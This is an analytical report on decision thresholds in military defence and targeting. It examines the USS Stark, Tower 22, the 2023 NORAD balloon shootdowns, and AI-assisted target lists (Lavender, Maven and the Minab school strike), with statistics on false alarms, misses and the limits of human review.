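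Recordings limit another weakness of accident inquiries, their reliance on memory. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* recounts that Crowe first told the public the airliner had been diving outside its usual corridor. Several crew members sincerely remembered a height of about 2,400 metres at or near the time of launch. Fogarty traced one such memory to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling. Without the tapes, the false descent might have become the accepted explanation. Navies could also use recordings from ordinary watches to count the alarms that crews correctly rejected, a comparison that accident inquiries lack.

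Inquiries also follow when a crew holds fire and a missile hits its ship, and investigators then look for warnings that the crew should have acted on. Fogarty listed one such case, the Iraqi attack on the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire.

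## Missed attacks and the effect of lowering the threshold

Although mistaken shootdowns are a reason for longer checks, missed attacks are a reason to act sooner, but only if the defender had some evidence to act on. If no sensor picks up the attacker (a sensor miss), the software and the crew have nothing to judge, and only a different sensor or better protection could help. If the software discards the signal, or people see the track but wait or take it for something harmless (a threshold miss), acting on weaker evidence might have prevented the loss.

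### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was at war with Iran and regularly attacked merchant ships. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 such missions in nine months and struck 40 ships, but had never attacked an American warship. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the pilot relied on radar in the dark and apparently never saw the Stark.

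The crew knew about the fighter because an American radar aircraft had been tracking it for about an hour. The timeline comes mainly from Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal inquiry, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form.

| Local time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20:15 | | Captain Glenn Brindel tells the officer in charge of the operations room to keep a close eye on the aircraft |
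| 20:58 | 130 km | The ship's own radar picks it up |
| 21:03 | 80 km | A radar operator asks to send a radio warning, and the officer answers "No, wait" |
| 21:05 | 60 km | The fighter turns towards the ship, and nobody in the room notices |
| 21:07 | 42 km | The fighter launches its first missile; the officer notices the turn |
| 21:08 | 22 km | The ship sends two radio warnings, and the fighter launches its second missile |
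| 21:09 | | Both missiles hit |

The officer had assumed that the fighter would fly past, which was a reasonable guess from the record of earlier flights. But an Exocet had a nominal range of about 70 kilometres, so an aircraft flying past could still have attacked. According to a briefing the ship received in February, a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. At 21:02 the fighter's radar had also locked on to the Stark for several seconds.

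The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and nobody was at the weapons control position. The crew armed the launchers for chaff (metal strips that confuse a missile's radar) only seconds before the first hit. The ship never turned to give its weapons a clear line of fire.

None of these preparations required the crew to decide that the fighter was hostile. Sending a radio warning, turning the ship and arming the chaff launcher, like releasing decoys, require much weaker evidence than firing a missile. Three days earlier, the destroyer USS Coontz had done all three when another Iraqi Mirage came within about 70 kilometres. It had also put a missile on its launcher but did not fire it. That pilot never turned towards the ship, but one encounter is not enough to show that the ship's readiness was the reason.

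It is also uncertain whether an earlier warning would have saved the Stark. The ship sent two warnings, but the first missile was already on its way by then, and the Iraqi pilot denied hearing them. The Naval Institute article argues that he could not have ignored a fire-control radar locking on to his aircraft. Sharp's inquiry concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. But the Phalanx had a wiring fault that made it fail some tests, and the missiles arrived near the edge of its firing arc.

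The crew's failure to react to the fighter was a threshold miss, but there may also have been a sensor miss. The ship's electronic-warfare receiver should have detected the missiles' radar signals, yet neither operator saw a warning. The receiver's library of missile signals may have been faulty or out of date. One operator had also switched off the audible alarm, later explaining that it went off too easily and interfered with other work. If the receiver did detect the missiles, earlier false alarms contributed to this miss, and an even more sensitive alarm would have given the operator more reason to silence it.

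### The rules before and after the Stark

The rules in effect that night already allowed a captain to use force against an imminent attack. They also included the sentence "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The Stark's captain therefore had the authority to defend the ship, but the crew did not think the situation called for it. The Naval Institute article suggests that commanders' concern about an embarrassing clash with a nearly friendly country had encouraged restraint.

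The Navy then revised the rules. In the U.S. Department of Defense's inquiry report on the Vincennes, Admiral Crowe attributes the revision directly to the attack on the Stark. The revised rules emphasised that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. In September 1987 the United States reissued a notice warning pilots that they could be at risk if they flew in a threatening manner or did not answer a request to identify themselves. The old rules had also allowed captains to fire first, so the revision probably changed what captains thought their superiors expected more than it changed their legal powers.

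In April 1988, President Reagan also allowed American warships to defend neutral tankers under attack, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Authorizes Defense of Neutral Ships in Gulf*. Before then, ships could only manoeuvre aggressively to deter such attacks, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. The change gave American ships more reasons to fight Iranian gunboats, as the Vincennes was doing when it shot down an airliner that July, but it did not lower the threshold for identifying aircraft.

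Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for the decision to fire, which is direct evidence that the earlier miss influenced the later false alarm. It does not show how much, since the Navy had also received intelligence that Iran might attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and the gunboat battle would have made any captain more suspicious.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. Three explanations became public within 15 months.

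| When it became public | Explanation | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | The defenders mistook the drone for a returning American one | Threshold miss |
| February 2024 | The drone probably flew too low for anyone to detect it | Sensor miss |
| April 2025 | Radar showed an unknown object about four minutes before impact, and nobody assessed it | Threshold miss |

Anonymous officials gave the first explanation in The Boston Globe's *Mix-up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, US officials say* (2024). The second came from the military's initial assessment, which The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* describes. The third is the most reliable because it comes from the full Army investigation, although the Army withheld over half of the report, which is more than 4,500 pages long.

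According to an account of that investigation in Stars and Stripes (2025), the watch team was following a returning American drone at 5:30 a.m. A minute later an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south, but the team kept its attention and its surveillance camera on the American drone. The explosion came at 5:35. The returning drone thus contributed by distracting the team, but the investigation does not support the first claim, that the team saw the attacker and mistook it for friendly.

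In a somewhat different account, the team members said they had not seen the drone on their screens, only two objects that they judged to be birds or too far away to matter. The radars did not classify objects as drones, so people had to do this near the end of a 12-hour shift. About 90 minutes earlier, they had received a report that militias were discussing an attack. That should have lowered the amount of evidence they required, but the only response was an instruction to "stay vigilant". The Army later shortened the shifts to eight hours.

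A lower threshold for firing would have achieved little, because the base had no weapon that could shoot down a drone and relied on electronic jamming. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had refused the base's requests for such a weapon and a better radar. The existing equipment may also have been unreliable. An airman who served there in 2023 told The Intercept (2024) that one radar was broken 80 per cent of the time.

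A lower threshold could have saved lives, since four minutes was probably enough for many of the 350 people on the base to reach a bunker. Suppose a false alarm takes half an hour of each person's time, or 175 hours in all. Three people who die with 40 years left to live lose about a million hours in total. Counting only time, saving those three lives would justify about 6,000 false alarms. The practical limit on false alarms is much lower, because people exhausted by hundreds of needless runs to the bunkers would stop running. But it would still allow an alarm whenever an unknown object approached after a specific warning.

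The watch team had another reason to hesitate. An enlisted soldier led the night shift, and the investigation found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". A crew that feels it must be nearly certain before waking the base is applying a high threshold, even if no written rule requires one.

### Port Shuaiba

On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's investigation found that radar "or other defensive measures" had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). A lower classification threshold could not have helped, because the system had no track to classify.

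MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026) identifies the weapon as a jet-powered version of the Shahed attack drone. It dived vertically onto the headquarters, according to News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). Soldiers heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before impact, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. That was probably too little warning for anyone to reach a bunker.

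The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. and left when a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38. The drone struck about 20 minutes later. Giving an all-clear also requires judging evidence, in this case the absence of detections. An empty screen makes the odds that a certain type of drone is approaching about ten times lower if the radar detects nine in ten drones of that type, but leaves the odds unchanged if it detects none of them. Anyone who gives an all-clear therefore needs to know which weapons the sensors can detect.

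Military briefers told the families that the drone's technology had been "undetectable" at the time. That claim is stronger than the finding that the available sensors did not detect it. Soldiers had complained that the port was poorly defended against drones, and other sensors or stronger shelters might have helped. The Army, which was investigating its own preparations, recommended no disciplinary action and released a heavily redacted report.

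"Not detected" can also mean either that a radar received no usable echo or that its software removed the echo before anyone saw it. The published findings do not establish which happened at Port Shuaiba. Three years earlier, North America's air defence command learned how much radar data its software had been removing.

### North America in February 2023

In early February 2023 a large Chinese balloon crossed the United States before an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. The joint US-Canadian North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) then adjusted its radars to show smaller and slower objects. In three days, fighters shot down three more objects, over Alaska, Canada's Yukon territory and Lake Huron. President Biden said on 16 February that all three were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

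The main adjustment was to speed filters. A radar can measure how quickly an object moves towards or away from it, and a filter uses that speed to remove clutter. If the filter removes everything slower than 150 kilometres an hour, for example, operators see airliners and bombers but no birds, weather or drifting balloons. The object over Alaska moved at 30 to 65 kilometres an hour, so such a filter would have removed it before any person or classifier could judge it, even if it had carried a weapon.

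NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, said that in 2021 the military had not routinely analysed up to 98 per cent of its radar data. Analysing all of it would have meant examining up to 50 times as much data, most of it harmless. Greater sensitivity can also cause more false alarms. After Washington's air defences were upgraded to detect small, slow objects, birds set off false alerts several times a month in some seasons, according to The War Zone's *Here Is What Really Happened With That Mysterious Washington D.C. Air Defense*.

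February 2023 comes close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances change one factor and observers can compare the results before and after. The number of balloons in the sky is unlikely to have jumped within a week, so most of the increase in detections probably came from the new filter settings and closer attention. The shootdowns are harder to attribute, because people still had to decide whether to fire, and the Chinese balloon had also made it politically riskier to let another object pass.

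The defenders had far more time than the crew of the Stark. Radar detected the Alaskan object at 9 p.m. on 9 February, and a fighter shot it down at about 10:45 the next morning, nearly 14 hours later. Pilots inspected it twice and found that nobody was on board. NORAD first detected the Lake Huron object over Montana the day before it was destroyed, lost it for a time, then tracked it again by radar and by eye.

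The inspections still did not establish what the objects were for, partly because fighters fly much faster than balloons. A jet flying at 700 kilometres an hour past an object drifting at 50 in the same direction stays within 500 metres of it for less than six seconds. Some pilots returning from Alaska reported interference with their sensors while others did not, and some could see no means of propulsion.

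More passes would have produced better descriptions, but a weather balloon and a small surveillance balloon can look alike from outside. Information from the objects' owners, or the equipment itself, would have been better evidence. In the Lake Huron case, such evidence came only after the shootdown. Documents released in November 2024 showed that recovered debris came from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment.

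Officials can reasonably defend the decision to fire. The Alaskan object was at about 12,000 metres, where airliners fly, and the one over Lake Huron at about 6,100 metres. The Pentagon thought the Lake Huron object endangered aircraft and might be used for spying, though it did not consider it a military threat to people on the ground. Since nobody was on board, a false alarm would do far less harm than shooting down a crewed aircraft, so a much lower threshold was justified. But shooting was also risky, and the first missile fired over Lake Huron missed.

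### How one error changes the next decision

A miss should lower the threshold somewhat if it shows that attacks are more common than the defender thought. Before the Stark was hit, none of the 330 recorded Iraqi missions had ended in an attack on an American warship. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of a rare event, adds one imaginary attack and one imaginary harmless flight to the record. The estimated odds against an attack were therefore 331 to 1 before the Stark was hit and about 166 to 1 afterward. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio falls from about 17 to about 8.

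By this estimate, a captain should require half as much evidence after one attack. Many of the 330 flights may never have approached an American ship, but the reduction would be the same with a smaller count. The reduction applies only to similar flights. An Iraqi pilot's mistake is weak evidence of whether an aircraft leaving an Iranian airport is hostile, although the revised rules covered both kinds of flight.

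Blaming captains can shift the threshold further than the evidence justifies. Sharp's inquiry found that the Stark's captain had "failed to provide combat-oriented leadership", and a year later Crowe excused the captain of the Vincennes for firing. Another captain comparing the two outcomes would have seen less personal risk in firing than in waiting. The Navy's dismissal of the Gettysburg's captain in 2025 created the opposite incentive. False alarms can also lead to abrupt rule changes. Patriot units lost their authority to fire after the second shootdown of 2003.

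The order of events alone is weak evidence of such a shift. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in the same month as the Port Shuaiba attack, but that does not show that the drone strike made anyone quicker to shoot. The Stark and February 2023 cases are stronger evidence because officials linked the earlier miss to the later changes. But both cases come from the American military, and a miss that changed nothing would attract less attention.

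A force that keeps its raw radar recordings can test a new filter setting without waiting for another error. It can replay several ordinary weeks at the new setting and count how many more harmless objects would have appeared. It can then add simulated attackers to the same recordings and measure how many more of them the new setting detects and how much earlier it detects them.

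## Field evidence: AI-supported target lists in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

In planned strikes, the attacking force mostly decides how many targets its software lists and how long a person examines each one. Evidence of how forces have made these choices comes largely from anonymous officials, because armed forces rarely reveal which strikes their software helped to plan.

### How Lavender turned scores into a list

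In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine described Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to find members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The magazine relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examined each target independently. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the magazine's account as an example but stresses that its factual basis is disputed.

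According to that account, Lavender combined data on most of Gaza's residents and rated each person from 1 to 100. Signs that raised a rating included sharing a messaging group with a known militant and changing phones often. Anyone above a cut-off became a proposed target. An operator then checked that the person was male, because the groups had no known female operatives, and added him to the target list. A second program, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when he got home, and an attack followed.

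The cut-off is a decision threshold, and lowering it lengthens the list without any new intelligence. One officer told the magazine that the numbers changed all the time, depending on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the definition widened, the system began to propose police officers and civil defence workers. A broad definition is a different problem from a low threshold. Wolf separates deciding which class of people a force may attack from the later steps of classifying and finding each person. If the class is too broad, even a classifier that makes no errors will put civilians on the list.

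### What a 10 per cent error rate means

The officers said that the list reached as many as 37,000 people and that the army knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong. These figures imply that about 3,700 people were wrongly listed. They cannot be used to estimate deaths, because Israel did not attack everyone on the list, and strikes on homes also killed people who were not on it. The officers said the army had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior operative. A strike on a wrongly identified person could therefore kill a whole household with no military gain.

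The error rate reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. If analysts checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. The check could also have missed errors if the analysts compared Lavender's output with files that contained the same mistakes.

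The 10 per cent figure is the share of people on the list who did not belong there, not the share of harmless people whom the system mislabelled. Suppose, using totals invented for illustration, that Lavender rated 2 million people, of whom 40,000 were fighters. A list of 37,000 with 10 per cent errors would then include 83 per cent of the fighters and 0.19 per cent of everyone else. In the equal-width model, this corresponds to a d′ of about 3.9. The next table shows what happens when the cut-off moves while d′ stays the same.

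| Fighters caught | People on the list | Wrongly listed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28,800 | 800 | 3% |
| 83% | 37,000 | 3,700 | 10% |
| 90% | 45,700 | 9,700 | 21% |
| 95% | 64,200 | 26,200 | 41% |

Extending the list from 37,000 to 45,700 adds about 8,700 names, of whom roughly 6,000 are not fighters. The names nearest the cut-off are much less reliable than the average name on the list, so an error rate measured at one cut-off is a poor guide to the error rate among the names a lower cut-off would add. A commander who asks for more targets may still believe that nine in ten of the added names are right when most are wrong.

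### What a 20-second check can establish

The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike. One called himself a "stamp of approval". Kaza's volunteers classified simulated radar tracks in less time, but they had every fact they needed on one screen and a written decision tree to follow. In 20 seconds an analyst can read a name, confirm that it belongs to a man and perhaps notice an empty file. Listening to a suspect's calls, or finding out whether he has passed his phone to a relative, takes far longer.

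The check for sex catches few errors because male civilians pass it as easily as male fighters. If 90 per cent of the wrongly listed people were men, the check would remove 370 of the 3,700 and lower the share of errors from 10 to about 9 per cent. If half of them were women, it would remove 1,850 and lower the share to about 5 per cent.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it takes 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. The force could have struck the targets whose review was finished while the analysts checked the rest. Wolf acknowledges that this has drawbacks militarily, since the same number of operators would process fewer targets and stricter standards would let more real fighters escape notice. Some of those fighters might then kill people. But the reported method involved waiting for a man to come home, and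 he would probably come home again the next night, so an hour's review would probably not have lost the chance to strike him.

Locating the target is a further source of error. If the classification is right for 90 per cent of people, the location is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 86 per cent of strikes would be aimed at a real fighter who is present.

Israel has also argued that critics should look at the whole targeting process, not only the software. This is sound, because a hurried first review would matter much less if another team later examined each target using other sources. The officers and the military disagree about whether targets who were junior operatives received this second review, and outsiders have no records that could settle the question.

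### What Maven does and how well it recognises objects

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone footage for people and vehicles. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Google, the first main technology partner, left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and that the data company Palantir took over. The name now also covers the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program in which staff can view intelligence from many sources, choose targets and match weapons to them. According to Military Times, the system uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

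Public accuracy figures concern the recognition of objects in images. They are old, and they come from different tests.

| System | Conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First Maven models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Maven, data published in 2024 | Overall | About 60% |
| Human analysts, data published in 2024 | Overall | 84% |
| Maven, data published in 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |
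| Experimental Air Force system, 2021 | Real conditions | About 25% |

The first row comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The other rows come from Military Times, which takes the 2024 figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published. The version of Maven that American forces used in Iran in 2026 may be better. None of these figures comes with a false-alarm rate.

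A force may reasonably use software that is less accurate than its analysts because the software is faster. If analysts have time to examine only 100 of 1,000 vehicles, they will correctly identify 84, while software that examines them all will correctly identify 600. But the software will also get 400 wrong, and someone has to find those errors before they lead to a strike.

The Air Force test shows that a system's own confidence can be a poor guide to its errors. The system's stated confidence was 90 per cent when it was right about a quarter of the time. That confidence implies odds of 9 to 1 in favour, but the true odds were about 3 to 1 against, so the system overstated the odds by a factor of about 27. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, attributed the error to training on the wrong data.

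Recognising an object correctly is also not enough to justify an attack. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. The American military rejected Barakat's claim of harm, and Shabibi notes that it never released the results of a second review.

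### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published Shabibi's investigation with The Intercept in November 2026. The investigation compares alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
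| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

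The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If 9 of the first 64 strikes (14 per cent) and 31 of the next 153 (20 per cent) harmed civilians, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +17 percentage points. The rise in the number of strikes is to be expected from a tool that finds more targets faster, but also from several other changes made at about the same time.

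In early 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened this rule and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019) gives Amnesty International's strike counts, which help to separate the effect of the new rules from that of the new software. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the declaration, or about 3.8 a month from April to December, and 47 in 2018, or 3.9 a month. The pace of strikes rose months before Maven arrived and barely changed in the first year afterwards. It then tripled to 12 a month, with 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019. Maven might have contributed to this second rise if staff needed a year to learn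 to use it, but a change in the fighting might also have contributed.

The looser rules applied for only about nine of the 24 months before Maven's arrival and for all 24 months after it, so a simple before-and-after comparison attributes some of their effect to the software. The death count also depends on how much investigators could document. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had counted at least 71 civilian deaths since 2007, while the American military acknowledged two. The newer minimum is 104 deaths for only four of those years.

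Shabibi concludes that it is almost impossible to establish what AI contributed, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. With that information, researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. Harm per strike did not visibly fall, which weakens the claim that Maven made strikes safer, although looser rules could have hidden a real improvement. Palantir told the investigators that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war.

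### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the American target database still classified it as part of one.

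| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the building inside the military compound |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance |
| 2019 | An American analyst records changes at the site in a tool with no link to the target database |
| 2019 to 2026 | Analysts review the building several more times, but nobody corrects the database |
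| Early 2026 | Analysts rush to update thousands of Iranian records before the war |
| 28 February 2026 | The missiles hit the school |

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes the 2019 note. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, so staff use both. At least two tools that analysts use to record what they see in images have historically not been connected to MIDB. The analyst had found the error seven years before the strike, but the people who chose the target did not learn of it.

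The record entered Maven with many others, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Listing proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had reduced much of this work to minutes. Analysts, lawyers and commanders still reviewed the targets. The New Indian Express reported that they remained highly confident the site was military. More reviewers with the same information would therefore probably have changed little.

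They did have one reason for doubt, because the targeting system displayed warnings about records that had not been updated for years, according to a July CNN report relayed in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). A senior officer had to approve any target with such a warning before it joined the list, according to Antena 3's *Culisele atacului american*, a Romanian summary of the same report. Commanders approved some of these targets anyway, to save time. Analysts had first updated the records of missile sites, aircraft and other mobile or dangerous targets, leaving many fixed sites with data more than ten years old.

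Prioritising the most dangerous targets made sense, but it meant that the records nobody had time to check were mostly of buildings, which would still be there a week later. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, however, and waiting might have given people and equipment time to leave a naval headquarters once the war began.

### Poor records or too much haste

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave the first detailed explanation of the strike. It quoted former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who said human analysts had missed or failed to record public information about the school. In this account, AI would have been unlikely to make such a mistake because it can take in far more information than they can. But the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and the compound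 was probably on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Reviewers who saw only the old data had little reason to question it.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation later put more weight on haste and trust in the software. They told the Los Angeles Times that the order for an overwhelming attack had shortened the schedule, and that some staff at U.S. Central Command relied too much on Maven. The officials did not know why some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

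These accounts mostly explain different parts of the failure. Poor record-keeping explains why the database was wrong, and haste helps to explain why nobody corrected it in the last days before the strike. The accounts conflict on whether reviewers had reason to doubt the record. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, it is hard to maintain that reviewers had little reason for doubt, at least for the commanders who approved flagged targets. Albergotti wrote in March, before the warnings became public.

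Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first director, supports parts of both accounts. He told Albergotti that people might come to rely too heavily on machine outputs and cut short their own review. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* also quotes him as saying that no command has an excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career over two decades.

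The Pentagon had meanwhile cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory. If the team had been given three ten-hour days to examine 1,000 targets, ten people could have spent 18 minutes on each target, and one person less than two minutes. Eighteen minutes is enough to look at a recent satellite image and search the internet for a site's name. The Los Angeles Times cautions that it is unclear whether the team's usual checks would have raised questions about this school.

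In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that American forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, the old database entry was not the only evidence for the target. The mission also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base next door. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the American government rejected the findings.

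The Pentagon has not released its own investigation, although investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing another CNN report, says that by early July military leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Central Command had also restricted access to interviews with those involved, even for commanders who were still launching strikes. It remains unclear whether the command put this site through target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind each target, or whether people working in Maven could see the warnings about old records. Without knowing this, outsiders cannot tell how much of the failure came from the software's design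 and how much from a decision to overrule it.

No one outside the military knows how common such errors were, either. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary citing Reuters. One error in 13,500 would be a rate of 0.007 per cent. But the number of wrong targets could be much higher, because a strike on a disused warehouse with an outdated record would attract far less attention than one on a school.

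### Checks that draw on the same record

A human check can catch a false target only if the reviewer has information from outside the source of the error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets have become civilian sites since anyone last updated their records. Five reviewers examine each target in turn, but all read the same record, so each has only a 2 per cent chance of noticing a problem. About nine of the ten wrong targets will pass all five reviews. If one person instead compares each target's record with a recent photograph and recognises 90 per cent of the civilian sites, only one wrong target will remain. That person may also question 5 per cent of the genuine targets, or about 50, which then need another look.

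Similarly, the Patriot batteries near Karbala confirmed each other's false missile detection because they used the same kind of radar and software. At Minab, evidence independent of the database was easy to find. The school had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings, and a satellite image from December 2025 showed dozens of people who seemed to be playing in the yard. Any of these could have contradicted the database.

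A warning that a record is old is a weaker kind of independent information, because it shows only that the record is less reliable than it looks, not that the site is a school. If one site in 200 changes its use each year, a record made last month is almost certainly still right, while a ten-year-old one has about a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Commanders would find that 19 in 20 sites with ten-year-old records had not changed, and crews tend to stop heeding warnings that are needless this often. For a fixed target, however, heeding the warning only means waiting for a new photograph.

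Lavender's reported check, which was whether the target was male, failed this test differently. It was separate from the data behind the man's rating, but it did almost nothing to distinguish fighters from other men. Useful verification would have required evidence likely to distinguish a fighter from a civilian with suspicious phone habits, such as a recorded conversation or a second source who knew him. Finding and assessing such evidence takes longer than 20 seconds.

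### Using AI to look for doubtful targets

Defenders of military AI respond to the Minab strike by arguing for more automation, used to check targets as well as propose them. Albergotti points out that even an internet search could have prevented the strike. Computer vision can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, and reviewers could already request this comparison when they noticed an anomaly. The Los Angeles Times describes a proposal to check every target automatically against public sources such as Google Maps and refer mismatches to a person.

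This would use the attacker's time well. If a tool performed as well as the reviewer with the recent photographs, it would flag about 59 of the 1,000 targets, nine of them wrongly. At an hour each, people could check the flagged targets in 59 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all the targets. Six people could finish in a day, even on the late-February schedule.

Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what share of wrong targets the function detects or how many sound ones it flags. A tool that searches only the official database can find an old date or a contradiction between entries, but it could not have found the analyst's note, which was in a separate system.

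Public sources can be wrong too, and an enemy who knows that a map label protects a building could mislabel a barracks as a school. A mismatch should therefore lead a person to look for more evidence, but should not automatically rule the site in or out as a target. The targets that the tool doesn't flag may be the greater danger. Even before Maven had this function, some Central Command staff felt reassured when it raised no warning. If the new function misses one wrong target in ten, people who stop checking unflagged targets will approve that target with more confidence than before.

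## What law and military policy require when there is doubt

The laws of war include rules for attackers who are unsure what they are attacking. A rule about doubt sets a decision threshold, and a duty to check uses part of the time budget. The treaties give no number for the threshold or the checking time, so armed forces decide much of this in their own policies.

### Doubt, verification and cancellation

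The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 50 requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 similarly requires an attacker to presume, when in doubt, that the enemy is not using homes, schools and other normally civilian places for military action. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

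The presumption of civilian status applies only when someone has doubts. The reviewers who approved the strike on Minab reportedly remained confident that the school was a military site, so its protection depended on the duty to verify. The duty to cancel an attack lasts as long as the attacker can still stop the weapon, which for an interceptor with an abort command includes part of its flight.

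These rules apply less directly to air defence than to planned strikes. The Protocol's definition of an attack includes defensive fire, but its detailed protections mainly concern civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to spare civilians. According to the Red Cross's commentary on the treaty, this is slightly less demanding than doing everything feasible. None of these rules protects an armed force from its own weapons, so the crews of the Tornado and the F/A-18s depended entirely on their own side's procedures.

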